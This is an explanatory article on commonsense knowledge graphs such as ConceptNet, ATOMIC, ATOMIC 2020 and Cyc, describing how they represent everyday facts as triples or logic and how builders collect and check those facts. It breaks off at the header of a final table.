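# Commonsense knowledge graphs and machine inference beyond perception

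## What a commonsense knowledge graph is and what it is for

A commonsense knowledge graph is a collection of everyday facts that a computer program can look up and chain together. Each fact is a labelled link between two concepts or events, such as "bread belongs in a basket" or "a tired person wants to rest". Artificial intelligence researchers have been compiling these collections since the 1980s, because a program that reads stories or tidies kitchens needs this knowledge and people seldom put it into words. Two of the best known are ConceptNet, which is strongest on objects and the meanings of words, and ATOMIC, which covers the causes and effects of everyday events.

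### What a detector returns and what a person infers

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a table beside a full glass of water. An object detector, a program that finds and names the things in an image, returns the labels "cat", "table" and "glass", each with a box around part of the picture and a confidence score. A person looking at the same photograph also thinks that the cat may knock the glass over, which would wet the floor and annoy the owner, though the picture shows none of this. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision*, a survey by Mahmud, Barua and colleagues (2026), uses nearly the same example, in which a conventional detector finds a cat on a table with a score of 95%, but its output gives no clue to the cat's expression or next move.

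The labels come from perception and the rest is inference. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), which introduced a large set of questions about film stills, calls these recognition and cognition. In one still, people sit at a table in a diner. Recognition identifies the people, plates and cups, but it takes cognition to infer that they have already ordered and that the pancakes are for the customer another diner is pointing at while looking at the server. Even an accurate description can leave out much of what is happening. In an example from *VisualCOMET* (2020), a man clings to a statue in the water. A caption about a man in a black shirt swimming would be correct but would miss the ship that has probably just sunk.

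People also infer things about the present that they can't see. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) lists unseen objects that a viewer infers from a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen: a table under the yellow tablecloth, pegs behind the hanging scissors, and a hot-water knob behind the dish rack. The viewer also knows that pulling the handles opens the cabinets. Perception itself can depend on inference, since the far chair in the photograph is recognisable only because its visible top matches the chair on the near side. A robot that fails to make such inferences can make mistakes. Davis and Marcus imagine a robot waiter that picks up a cracked glass and has to work out that it should not pour the wine.

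Mahmud and colleagues put the combination of the two into a formula. With X for what the camera observed, K for background knowledge and Y for an outcome such as a spill, they write

P(Y | X, K) = P(Y | X) × P(Y | K)

This conveys the idea, but the arithmetic is wrong. If each factor gives two possible outcomes a probability of one half, the products are a quarter each and add up to a half, but probabilities must add up to one. Correcting this would require dividing the product by P(Y), the probability of the outcome before any evidence, and rescaling the result. It would also require assuming that the observation and the background knowledge are independent given the outcome. That assumption is questionable in the cat example, because general knowledge about cats is relevant to this glass only if there is a cat in the picture. Observation determines which stored facts matter, and Mahmud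 and colleagues list the efficient retrieval of relevant facts as an open problem.

### Everyday facts and encyclopaedic facts

*Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues, 2021) defines commonsense knowledge as information that people typically have and that helps them make sense of everyday situations. Speakers leave it out because they can assume that listeners have it too. Someone telling the story of the cat, for example, doesn't add that water runs downwards. The paper traces this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, one of which is to give no more information than the occasion requires.

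The omission does no harm between people, but it leaves a program that learns from text without the missing knowledge. Davis and Marcus use a pair of sentences by the computer scientist Terry Winograd to show how much a reader supplies. In both, a city council refuses demonstrators a permit, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated violence. The grammar is the same, so a reader can tell who "they" are only by knowing something about how councils and demonstrators usually regard violence.

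Encyclopaedic knowledge, by contrast, concerns particular named things. For example, it is common sense that houses have rooms, but not that the Palace of Versailles has 700 of them (Ilievski, Szekely and Schwabe, 2020). *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata*, the source of this example, examines how much common sense there is in Wikidata, the large public database that accompanies Wikipedia. It counts a fact as common sense only if the fact is about concepts rather than named entities, involves concepts that most people know, and belongs to no specialist field. "A wheel is part of a car" meets these criteria, but "cholesterol is a component of the cell membrane" does not.

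To apply these tests by machine, they removed every item with a capital letter in its label, then every link containing a word or phrase rarer than about one in a million in ordinary usage. They also checked the 50 most frequent relations by hand and removed the biological and other specialist ones. That left 106,103 links, very few of which recorded where ordinary things such as bread are found. Wikidata's location relation is well filled for named entities such as the Eiffel Tower, but it occurred only 159 times among common concepts.

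ConceptNet's makers drew the same distinction in *ConceptNet at SemEval-2017 Task 2* (2017), which presents the graph as a guide to frequently used words and phrases, in contrast to graphs that serve as large gazetteers of named entities. ConceptNet still contained some geographical facts, such as Shenzhen's being in China, which Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) had to remove when they reused part of the graph for an enlarged version of ATOMIC in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*.

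### Nodes, relations and paths

A commonsense knowledge graph stores knowledge as triples, each made up of a head, a relation and a tail. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) represents the fact that a dog has a tail as (dog, HasA, tail). Heads and tails are the nodes of the graph, and the relation labels the link, or edge, from head to tail. The direction matters for most relations, since (tail, HasA, dog) would be false. A node can also be a whole event. In ATOMIC, for example, the head "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment" is linked to the likely reaction, that PersonY will feel flattered. Each project has its own fixed list of relations.

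Five triples are enough for a small graph about the cat and the glass. The facts are made up for this example, and the relation names come from ConceptNet.

- (glass, AtLocation, table)
- (glass, UsedFor, holding water)
- (cat, CapableOf, knocking over a glass)
- (knocking over a glass, Causes, wet floor)
- (wet floor, Causes, annoyed owner)

A program starts by matching the detector's label "cat" to the node of that name. It then follows CapableOf to knocking over a glass, and Causes from there to the wet floor. Such a chain is called a path. One more step would reach the annoyed owner. The two triples about where glasses stand and what they hold are not on the path, but could help answer other questions. Because CapableOf records only what a cat can do, the program can conclude only that the floor *may* get wet. Even that conclusion depends on the glass being full, a fact that comes from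 the photograph rather than the graph.

Speer and colleagues give a path in ConceptNet that connects cars with licences: (car, UsedFor, driving), (driving, FormOf, drive), (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license). The middle link only connects two forms of the same word. Earlier versions of ConceptNet reduced "driving" and "drive" to a single node, but version 5.5 keeps them separate, so without the FormOf link a program following this path from "car" would stop at "driving".

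Each edge in ConceptNet also has a weight, a number that expresses how strongly the edge supports its statement. Hwang and colleagues discarded triples with a weight of 0.5 or less after a pilot check found them unreliable. The weight doesn't show how often a fact holds. In a fragment of ConceptNet that Davis and Marcus examined, one link always held (eating involves swallowing), another held frequently (a person desires to eat), and another held only occasionally (a person is at a restaurant), yet all had the same form. A program that chains several occasional facts as if each always held will soon reach a false conclusion.

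### Conclusions that new information can cancel

Some chains of inference are certain as long as their premises hold. If Lassie is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then Lassie is a mammal, whatever else we learn. Most everyday inference is less secure. In the animal taxonomy that Davis and Marcus use for the Lassie example, the category Bird has the property of flying. Robins inherit this property by default, but penguins don't, because the taxonomy explicitly cancels it for them. Default inferences like this are defeasible, meaning that they are reasonable on present information but new information can cancel them. Davis and Marcus use the broader term "plausible reasoning" for reaching conclusions that are reasonable given what is known but not guaranteed, and they find it in almost all commonsense reasoning.

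Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, which means that if a set of premises entails a conclusion, the same premises plus any new one still entail it. Defeasible reasoning lacks this property. If we learn that someone has glued the glass to the table, or that the cat is a china ornament, we no longer infer a wet floor, although all five triples are still true.

A triple alone cannot record its exceptions. Hwang and colleagues partly addressed this in their enlarged graph, ATOMIC 2020, by adding a relation called HinderedBy. In one example, X wants to adopt a cat but then finds out about a cat allergy. The graph contains 106,658 such hindrances, which a program can compare with the situation before drawing a conclusion. This check will always be incomplete, because nobody could list everything that might stop a cat from spilling a glass of water.

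A triple missing from a commonsense graph should be treated as unknown rather than false, which is called the open-world assumption. People read a railway timetable under what logicians call the closed-world assumption, so if it doesn't list a 9.15 train, they conclude that no train leaves at 9.15. Ilievski, Szekely and Schwabe observed that ConceptNet linked barbecues to garages but not to parks. A program that treated missing triples as false would conclude that nobody holds a barbecue in a park. To record that something is false, builders have to store the negative explicitly, as ATOMIC 2020 does with (baker, NotDesires, bad yeast).

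People sometimes infer that something did not happen because they have not heard about it, and Davis and Marcus include this among the forms of plausible reasoning. Someone who has heard nothing about a fire next door concludes that there was none. This inference works because they would almost certainly have heard about a fire so close. It works badly with commonsense graphs because they have large gaps.

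### From the Advice Taker to ATOMIC

The ambition is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In November 1958 John McCarthy presented "Programs with Common Sense" at a symposium in Teddington, England. It proposed the Advice Taker, which he and Minsky soon described in a progress report as a system for instructing a computer in declarative sentences as well as commands. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, pursued the idea on a large scale, with experts writing everyday knowledge in formal logic. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, estimated that the project had by then taken a person-century of work and produced about a million handmade axioms. Open Mind Common Sense, which started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1999, instead asked the public for plain sentences over the web, and more than 15,000 people contributed over a million facts in English. ConceptNet began by converting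 those sentences into a graph, and by version 5.5 it had grown to more than 21 million edges, mostly by adding dictionary material. These collections consisted mainly of facts about categories and things. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, therefore paid crowd workers to write down what people want, feel and do before and after some 24,000 everyday events, which produced 877,108 if-then triples. ATOMIC 2020 added physical objects, the order of events and what hinders them, for a total of 1.33 million triples.

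Two kinds of neural network are common in work with these graphs. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict words from the words around them, and it picks up many everyday facts in the process. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list from the lists of neighbouring nodes, so that information spreads along the links. Hwang and colleagues built ATOMIC 2020 both as a store for programs to consult and as training material from which a language model could learn to write new triples.

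The main question about the graphs' worth has since become how they relate to models. Mahmud and colleagues date the change in computer vision to 2022. After that, they write, large models learned so much common sense in training that many systems stopped using an outside knowledge source, which made those systems somewhat harder to interpret and control. Doubts about the graphs' practical value predate this change. In their 2021 survey, Ilievski and colleagues judged that such sources had a fairly limited effect on reasoning test results compared with language models, and that they helped most when a system had few or no training examples.

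## How everyday knowledge is written as nodes and relations

ConceptNet, ATOMIC and ATOMIC 2020 all store triples, but their nodes differ. A node is a word or short phrase in ConceptNet and a short description of an event or a person's state in ATOMIC. ATOMIC 2020 has both kinds. Cyc's builders started with something close to triples but had switched to formal logic by the late 1980s. The format determines which facts a builder can write down and how much a program can work out from them.

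### Words and phrases in ConceptNet

ConceptNet's nodes are words and phrases as people use them. It puts each term in lower case, joins its words with underscores and adds a language code, so "United States" becomes /c/en/united_states. The relations have the same English labels in every language. In an example from Speer and colleagues, a Portuguese sentence meaning "food is used for eating" goes into the graph under UsedFor, as an English one would.

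Some of the 36 core relations, such as UsedFor, AtLocation, CapableOf, Causes and HasPrerequisite, record how the world works, while others, such as Synonym, Antonym and FormOf, record facts about vocabulary. Seven hold in both directions, including the vaguest, RelatedTo, which indicates only that two terms are somehow related. The raw files contain further labels. In *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, Shen and Kejriwal (2020) counted 49 in version 5.7, including negative ones such as NotCapableOf and several imported from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

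ConceptNet 5.7 has 3.4 million English triples. Hwang and colleagues found that 90% of these are either taxonomic, recording what kind of thing something is, or lexical, recording how words relate. The other 340,000 or so describe uses, places, causes and the like, so the graph's total of more than 21 million edges is a poor guide to how much common sense it contains.

Some labels cover several meanings. HasContext can link a word to a topic, a technical field or a regional dialect. When Hwang and colleagues mapped ConceptNet's relations to their own, they had to split HasA between parts and properties, and ReceivesAction among four relations.

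The weight on each edge is a single number, so it cannot separate the different ways a fact may matter. A page titled *dog: has tail*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, takes that fact from ConceptNet and scores how plausible, typical, remarkable and salient it is. Having a tail is typical of dogs but hardly remarkable, since most other mammals have one too.

### Events and people in ATOMIC

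The head of an ATOMIC triple is a verb phrase with placeholders for people, so a fact about making coffee applies to anyone who makes it. PersonX is the one who acts, and PersonY is another person involved. The placeholders distinguish "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm", which probably describes an accident, from "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm", which may describe an assault. When a verb and its object rarely occurred together, Sap and colleagues replaced the object with a blank, turning "drinks dark roast in the morning" into "drinks ___ in the morning".

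Nine relations lead from these events. Those whose names begin with x concern PersonX, and those whose names begin with o concern anyone else. Hwang and colleagues illustrate all nine with the event "X gives Y gifts".

| Relation | What it records | Tail for "X gives Y gifts" |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | why X does it | to be thoughtful |
| xNeed | what X has to do first | buy the presents |
| xAttr | how others see X | generous |
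| xEffect | what happens to X afterwards | gets hugged |
| xReact | how X feels | good about oneself |
| xWant | what X wants to do next | hug Y |
| oEffect | what happens to others | Y blushes |
| oReact | how others feel | appreciated |
| oWant | what others want to do next | open the gift |

Sap and colleagues call all nine relations "if-then", although xIntent and xNeed describe what comes before the event. If X is giving gifts, for example, X must already have bought them. xWant covers what X chooses to do next, such as hugging Y, while xEffect covers what happens to X without X choosing it, such as getting hugged. There is no oIntent or oNeed because X, the person who acts, usually causes the event.

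The "others" need not appear in the event. For "PersonX calls the police", one oWant tail is that others want to dispatch some officers. Of ATOMIC's 877,108 triples, 521,334 link an event to another event, 212,598 to a mental state and 143,176 to a description of character.

### Objects, sequences and hindrances in ATOMIC 2020

ATOMIC 2020 keeps the nine social relations from the original ATOMIC and adds fourteen, seven for physical objects and seven for how events relate to each other (Hwang et al.).

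| Group | Relation | Example | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | ObjectUse | bread → make french toast | 165,590 |
| Physical | AtLocation | bread → basket | 20,221 |
| Physical | MadeUpOf | bread → dough | 3,345 |
| Physical | HasProperty | bread → nice to eat | 5,617 |
| Physical | CapableOf | baker → coat cake with icing | 7,968 |
| Physical | Desires | baker → quality ingredients | 2,737 |
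| Physical | NotDesires | baker → bad yeast | 2,838 |
| Event | isAfter | X runs out of steam → X exercises in the gym | 22,453 |
| Event | isBefore | X runs out of steam → X hits the showers | 23,208 |
| Event | HasSubEvent | X runs out of steam → become tired | 12,845 |
| Event | HinderedBy | X runs out of steam → drinks too much coffee | 106,658 |
| Event | Causes | X runs out of steam → takes a break | 376 |
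| Event | xReason | X runs out of steam → did not eat breakfast | 334 |
| Event | isFilledBy | X watches ___ anyway → the game | 33,266 |

The social relations still account for 923,657 of the 1,331,113 triples, or 69%. ObjectUse and HinderedBy are by far the largest additions. ObjectUse records affordances, the actions an object makes possible, and mixes ordinary uses with improvised ones. A popcorn bucket can hold popcorn, but someone going to a costume party might wear it as a hat. Both uses have the same label, so a program that looks up what the bucket is for retrieves both.

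HinderedBy covers several kinds of obstacle. Besides an allergy, someone might be unable to adopt a cat because there is no pet shop nearby or because their landlord forbids pets. xReason gives the circumstances behind an event, whereas xIntent gives the person's purpose. For example, X walks because the car has broken down (xReason) and in order to get home (xIntent). Causes covers consequences that can lie outside human control, such as bad weather leading to power cuts. It would also cover a spilled glass wetting the floor, but it has only 376 triples.

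### The same fact in Cyc

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show why triples may not be enough by comparing "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". As triples these would be (Swede, HasA, king) and (Swede, HasA, mother), which have exactly the same form. Yet all Swedes share one king, and they don't all share one mother. Logic separates the two with quantifiers, the symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"):

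- ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → KingOf(x, y))
- ∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x MotherOf(x, y))

In the first formula, one x serves for every Swede. In the second, each Swede y may have a different x.

The two formats differ in the same way when they express quantities. ConceptNet's format would express the fact that dogs have four legs as the first line below. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, gives the second line in its technology overview, Cyc (2021).

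- (dog, HasA, four legs)
- (relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)

The second line means that every dog has four legs among its body parts. 4 is a number and Leg is the term Cyc uses in its other assertions about legs, so a program could work out that two dogs have eight. In the triple, "four legs" is a phrase and a different node from "leg". Cyc also marks the assertion as true by default, so information about a three-legged dog overrides it only for that dog.

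A formula can contain variables too, which let a program apply a general rule to a particular case. A University of Rochester lecture starts from Dog(Snoopy) and the rule Dog(x) ⇒ Has-Tail(x). Putting Snoopy in place of x gives Has-Tail(Snoopy). ConceptNet contains (dog, HasA, tail), but a programmer using it has to decide whether the fact applies to every dog, and has to write the rule that passes it on to Snoopy. Cyc keeps such rules in the knowledge base. A glossary entry, Cyc's *Rule*, has one for birds:

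- (implies (isa ?BIRD FlightlessBird) (behaviorIncapable ?BIRD Flying-FlappingWings doneBy))

In English, if something is a flightless bird, it can't fly by flapping its wings.

Lenat and Marcus also work through a longer deduction about whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program has six axioms: people love their children; a daughter is someone's child; a first step is a significant accomplishment; people who see an event know who did what; people are happy when they find out that a loved one has accomplished something; and happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. For example, it combines the first two axioms to conclude that people love their daughters. The result is a strong argument rather than a proof, because most of these axioms have exceptions.

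ATOMIC's format could store the same inference in one triple, with the first step as the head, xEffect as the relation and "smiles" as the tail. The triple is much quicker to look up, but it covers only that event. Cyc's axioms would also cover a son's graduation, once someone had added that graduating is an accomplishment.

This generality made Cyc hard to build and run. Lenat and Marcus estimate that building Cyc took 2,000 person-years. In a footnote, Lenat discloses that over a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached Cyc's general theorem prover, the component that can in principle reason over any formula. The team quietly switched it off around 2013. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised modules, each fast at one kind of problem. One of them uses a precomputed graph of every chain of links for relations such as "is located in", so it can confirm in one step that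 Austin is in the Milky Way.

Few outsiders can examine Cyc. New York University's catalogue *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* lists it as having 25 million assertions and not being publicly available. Hwang and colleagues left it out of their comparison of graphs because its research licence had ended and a commercial one cost over $1 million. Cycorp's claim that its language can express anything a person can say in English is therefore hard to check.

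### What a bare triple cannot state

A triple links two things, but many everyday facts involve more. The Cyc overview gives the rule that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream, written as a formula with seven arguments, including the flow, the pipe, the diameter and the pressure. The overview compares triples to three-word sentences and doubts that anyone could follow ordinary English rewritten that way. However, it comes from a company that sells an alternative to triples, and the standard solution is to create a node for the event and attach each participant with a separate triple. A program must then retrieve all of these triples to recover the original fact. ATOMIC instead puts the participants in the text of the node.

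A triple can't express conditions either. For example, knocking over a glass wets the floor only if there is something in the glass. Triples also don't distinguish alternatives from joint requirements. Before drinking coffee, PersonX needs to brew it or buy it, and ATOMIC stores these as two xNeed triples. It would store two preparations the same way if both were necessary, so a robot planning from the graph couldn't determine whether it had to do one or both.

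HinderedBy makes some exceptions explicit, but a hindrance can have exceptions of its own. Hwang and colleagues consider the hypothesis that "X can't read" hinders "X writes stories", which fails if we know that X has written stories before. Cyc handles exceptions by letting more specific knowledge override defaults. It also groups assertions that share background assumptions into contexts called microtheories. "Fluorine is a gas", for instance, belongs to a microtheory about normal temperatures and pressures. Only assertions within the same microtheory must be consistent, so Cyc can hold contradictory rules from two experts in separate microtheories.

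In a graph, negation is just another relation label. People understand Desires and NotDesires as opposites, but the triple format allows the same head and tail to appear under both. Shen and Kejriwal trained a program to place ConceptNet's nodes and relations in a numerical space where similar items are close together. In that space, triples with NotDesires were almost indistinguishable from triples with Desires. A separate model could learn to tell them apart, so the data does contain some information about the difference, but a system that relies only on closeness is likely to confuse what people want with what they want to avoid.

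Some knowledge is about other statements or about a particular time. NYU's catalogue includes a Cyc assertion, from a representation of *Romeo and Juliet*, that when Romeo buys the poison, the apothecary wants not to be executed. The statement that he is not executed is nested inside a desire, and the desire inside a period of time. The nearest triple, (apothecary, NotDesires, execution), would turn this into a general fact about apothecaries.

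A word used as a node may have several senses. ConceptNet has one main node for "lead", whether it means the metal or the strap for a dog. Suppose it contained (walking a dog, HasPrerequisite, lead) and (lead, HasProperty, poisonous). Each triple is true in one sense of the word, but a program that chained them would infer that walking a dog requires something poisonous. ConceptNet 5.5 can separate nouns from verbs, but that wouldn't help here because the metal and the strap are both nouns. Its naming scheme allows finer distinctions, which that version didn't use.

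### What free text gains and what it costs

Speer and colleagues left "lead" ambiguous because ordinary text is ambiguous too, so a program can match words in a sentence to nodes without first working out which sense the writer meant. Sap and colleagues chose free text for ATOMIC because contributors take a long time to learn a large set of fixed categories, and such a set would probably leave out much of what people know. A contributor can record that PersonX "starts to panic" after calling the police, even if no one has defined panic. Language models can also use such phrases unchanged.

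Different contributors word the same thing differently, and a program that compares text exactly treats each wording as a new node. In ATOMIC 2020, the event "X runs out of steam" is linked to "tired" by xReact and to "become tired" by HasSubEvent. Of the 309,515 nodes in the original ATOMIC, only 47,356 (15%) appear more than once. Each of the rest appears in a single triple, so a program that reaches one of them as a tail cannot continue unless it finds another node with nearly the same meaning.

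ConceptNet is sparse as well. Shen and Kejriwal report 0.833 distinct nodes per triple, compared with 0.055 for Freebase, a graph of encyclopaedic facts, and 0.289 for WordNet, a dictionary database. The difference is probably exaggerated, because they used research extracts of Freebase and WordNet that favour well-connected entries. In a random sample of 4 million ConceptNet triples, about 6% of the nodes occurred both as a head and as a tail. A path that follows the direction of the links can pass only through such nodes. Sampling removes links, so the share in the whole graph should be higher.

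Phrases from different graphs need cleaning up before they can be matched. ATOMIC has "PersonX eats breakfast" where ConceptNet has "eat breakfast". To compare the two graphs, Hwang and colleagues put everything in lower case, removed punctuation and very common words, and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. They also deleted any person placeholder at the start of a phrase and changed later ones to "person". The two breakfast phrases then match, though "has breakfast" would still be a different node. But the cleaning also makes "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" identical, although Sap and colleagues had asked workers to mark who was who in such events because the difference matters.

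Free text also makes it harder to chain events. ATOMIC records that after "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", PersonY will want to compliment PersonX back. To predict what follows, a program has to recognise this as the original event with the roles reversed, despite the different wording, and then swap X and Y in every tail it reads. A logical formula would make the swap explicit through its variables, but here the program, or a language model working alongside it, has to interpret the phrase.

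### Parsing ATOMIC's phrases into changes of state

In *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, Balogh (2026) tried to turn ATOMIC's free text into structured descriptions of the world before and after each event. When John gives Mary a book, for example, (John, has, book) holds before and (Mary, has, book) holds afterwards. The aim was to test Roger Schank's 1970s theory that all events reduce to a few primitive actions, such as a transfer of possession or a change of place. A program produced the descriptions by matching ATOMIC's phrases against a set of patterns, so "goes to the store" became a change of location and "gets a promotion" became a change of possession.

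In a sample of 2,000 entries, 76.9% were classed as "generic". Changes of possession made up 8.5%, emotions 8.3%, other changes of state 4.3%, knowledge 1.1% and location 0.8%. The pattern-matching method probably accounts for much of this result, so the large generic class doesn't establish that everyday effects are too varied to sort. Balogh lists the pattern matching among the study's limitations and expects a parser based on a large language model to split the generic class into finer ones. The study reports no check of the patterns against human judgement. Even the specific classes may contain errors. A promotion, for example, is a possession only in a loose sense, and the pattern may simply have matched the word "gets".

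After the program had searched for recurring kinds of change, 1,085 of the study's 2,000 entries concerned what someone wants, needs, intends or is like. The earlier classification had no class for these. The totals suggest that they all went into the generic class, in which case they would make up about 70% of it. ATOMIC had already labelled them xWant, xNeed, xIntent or xAttr. Only 271 entries, about 14% of the sample, were still classed simply as a change of "state".

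So the 76.9% is mostly due to a short list of classes and a simple matcher, and a better parser could reduce it considerably. But sorting an entry by its label leaves the phrase itself unanalysed. If PersonX wants "to be friends", the program can record that a want has changed, but it doesn't represent what being friends involves.

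## How the facts are collected and checked

Builders fill a commonsense graph in four main ways. They ask people for facts, extract them from text, generate them with a language model, or merge existing graphs. All four methods introduce errors, so many projects pay people to rate a sample of the triples.

### Asking people

Open Mind Common Sense collected facts in plain English, which suited its contributors. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, describes them as thousands of non-experts. At first they typed whatever sentences they liked, and a program had to parse them afterwards. The site later offered templates with a blank, each tied to one relation. Someone who completed "A coat is used for ___" with "keeping warm" had in effect written a UsedFor triple.

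Some contributors entered statements that were not common sense. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) cites an early evaluation in which judges classed about 47% of the statements as general, such as "Birds often make nests out of grass", and 16% as specific facts, such as "Eritrea is part of Africa".

Sap and colleagues gave ATOMIC's contributors narrower tasks. They took common event phrases from stories, books and Wiktionary's list of idioms, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to answer questions about each one. For "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", workers said whether PersonX typically needs to do anything first, what PersonX probably wants to do next, and whether the event affects anyone else. They could answer "no" if a question didn't apply, or give up to four answers if it did. Up to three workers answered each question.

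Sap and colleagues then showed a sample of the answers to other workers, who considered 86.2% of them valid. The figure was 95.2% for how PersonX feels (xReact) but only 78.4% for how others see PersonX (xAttr), perhaps because a single act is weak evidence of character.

For ATOMIC 2020, Hwang and colleagues devised a separate task for each kind of knowledge. To collect hindrances, they turned events into wishes, such as "X wants to adopt a cat", and asked workers for personal, situational and social obstacles. For the order of events, workers wrote a three-sentence story around a given event. For ObjectUse, workers first listed the everyday items an event requires and what each is for, then thought of an unusual use for each item. Most of the other physical triples came from ConceptNet. Hwang and colleagues imported 172,000 of its triples after testing a random tenth of each selected relation.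 In three relations, including CapableOf, workers checked every triple, partly to remove prejudiced descriptions of people.

### Reporting bias

Collecting existing text costs much less than paying workers for answers. *Volunteers Created the Web* proposed mining web pages on the view that their writers had contributed common sense without intending to. But the selection is skewed, because people leave out what everyone knows and like to mention exceptions. This skew, which researchers call reporting bias, makes the number of times a fact appears in text a poor guide to how often it holds.

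*Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) found 238 literal mentions of cold fires in the English Wikipedia and 173 of hot ones. Such a count includes titles, such as Dean Koontz's novel *Cold Fire*, but a program that learns by counting would include them too. Counting can also mislead about how often events happen. News text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) takes this example from a 2013 study by Gordon and Van Durme.

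Colour shows the mechanism most clearly. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that texts are less likely to give any colour for an object that has one typical colour than for an object that comes in several. Writers have more reason to mention a banana's colour when it is green than when it is yellow. People who rely only on words can also be misled. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals matched the inadequate information in sighted people's speech.

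A graph extracted from text is likely to lack obvious facts and contain too many odd ones. Sap and colleagues said they paid people to supply facts instead for this reason. Another response is to choose texts written for readers who don't yet know the obvious facts. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* proposes children's books and similar material, and reports that further training on such texts made language models better at producing commonsense facts.

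### Extracting facts from text

In *TransOMCS*, Zhang, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) used triples that people had written to find more in text. They started with 207,407 English triples from ConceptNet and 37.9 million small graphs made from parsed sentences, whose links mark grammatical relations such as subject and object. For each triple, a program looked for graphs that contained all the words of the head and the tail, and recorded the grammatical path between the two.

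Suppose the triple is (song, UsedFor, sing) and the sentence is "She sings a song". In the parse, "song" is the object of "sings", which suggests the pattern that a verb's object is used for the action the verb names. Many such patterns are accidents, so Zhang and colleagues scored each pattern P for each relation r:

F(P | r) = C(P | r) × L(P) × U(P | r)

C is the number of times the pattern appeared with the relation, L is the pattern's length, and U measures how specific it is to that relation. Including L favours more complex patterns. Dividing each score by the total for the relation gives the pattern's share. Patterns with a share above 0.05 were kept, an average of 2.8 per relation. Applying these patterns to all the parses produced 18.5 million triples.

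The pattern above works for songs but can fail elsewhere. Applied to "She loves dandelions", it would produce (dandelion, UsedFor, love), a triple that raters in Hwang and colleagues' accuracy study declined to judge. Hwang and colleagues also found that over 2.2 million TransOMCS triples, about 12% of the total, had "I", "you", "he", "we" or "they" as their head, which makes them of little use to a program that needs facts about people in general.

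Zhang and colleagues expected errors, so they trained a classifier on human judgements to rank the triples. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad triples, it was right 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When workers rated 100 triples from the full graph, 56% passed. In the top-ranked 1%, 87% passed, close to the 92% for the original ConceptNet triples. That top 1% contains only about 185,000 triples, slightly fewer than the project started with, though nearly all of them are new.

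*Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums* (Romero, Razniewski and colleagues, 2019) presents Quasimodo, a system that extracts facts from what people take for granted in their questions. Someone who asks "Why do cats purr?" assumes that cats purr, a fact they might never have stated. Quasimodo collects such questions from four forums, including Reddit and Quora, and from search engines. Search companies keep their query records private, but their auto-completion suggestions reveal many of the popular queries. Quasimodo enters "why do cats" and records the suggestions, then tries "why do cats a", "why do cats b" and so on, lengthening the prefix until fewer than five suggestions come back. This yielded 11.6 million questions.

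Questions are also biased, because popular queries are often about sensational things. Quasimodo therefore checks its triples against Wikipedia, digitised books, image tags and the snippets that search engines display as answers. A statistical model combines these signals to remove triples that make no sense (programmers eat Python), aren't typical (programmers drink espresso), or may be true but wouldn't come to mind as facts about programmers (programmers visit restaurants). The collection has about 2.26 million properties for 80,000 concepts. Romero and colleagues report better coverage than earlier collections at similar quality. Hwang and colleagues left Quasimodo out of their comparison because it has many fine-grained relations instead of a short fixed list, so their comparison doesn't test this claim.

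### Generating facts with a language model

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had a language model, GPT-3, write the graph. They limited it to seven ATOMIC relations (HinderedBy and the six that describe PersonX). The method is named after knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, but here the large model's knowledge is first written out as text that people can inspect.

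To produce events, West and colleagues first chose 100 good ones from ATOMIC 2020 and put a random ten in each prompt as a numbered list, which GPT-3 continued. This gave 165,000 different events. A smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences for each event and relation. The prompts phrased each relation in ordinary English, so for xNeed the model completed a sentence beginning "For this to happen, X needed to". Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples, in a graph called ATOMIC-10X.

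People accepted 78.5% of a sample from this graph, compared with 86.8% for the same relations in ATOMIC 2020. To close the gap, West and colleagues trained a second model, the critic, to recognise bad triples. They collected human judgements on 10,000 generated triples, one judgement each, and used 8,000 for training and the rest for development and testing. In symbols, the two models combine as

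P(x) ∝ P_G(x | p) × A(x)

P_G(x | p) is the probability that GPT-3 writes triple x when given prompt p, and A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts the triple and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, GPT-3 generates all the triples first, and then those the critic rejects are deleted. The rejected triples include some whose phrases contradict each other, such as "X cannot find his shirt" with the result that X is wearing a shirt, and some whose event makes little sense in itself, such as having a fire in the bath.

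The critic scores each triple, so West and colleagues could choose any cutoff. The last column of the table shows the estimated number of acceptable triples in each version, calculated by multiplying its size by its acceptance rate.

| Version | Triples | Accepted by raters | Acceptable triples (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
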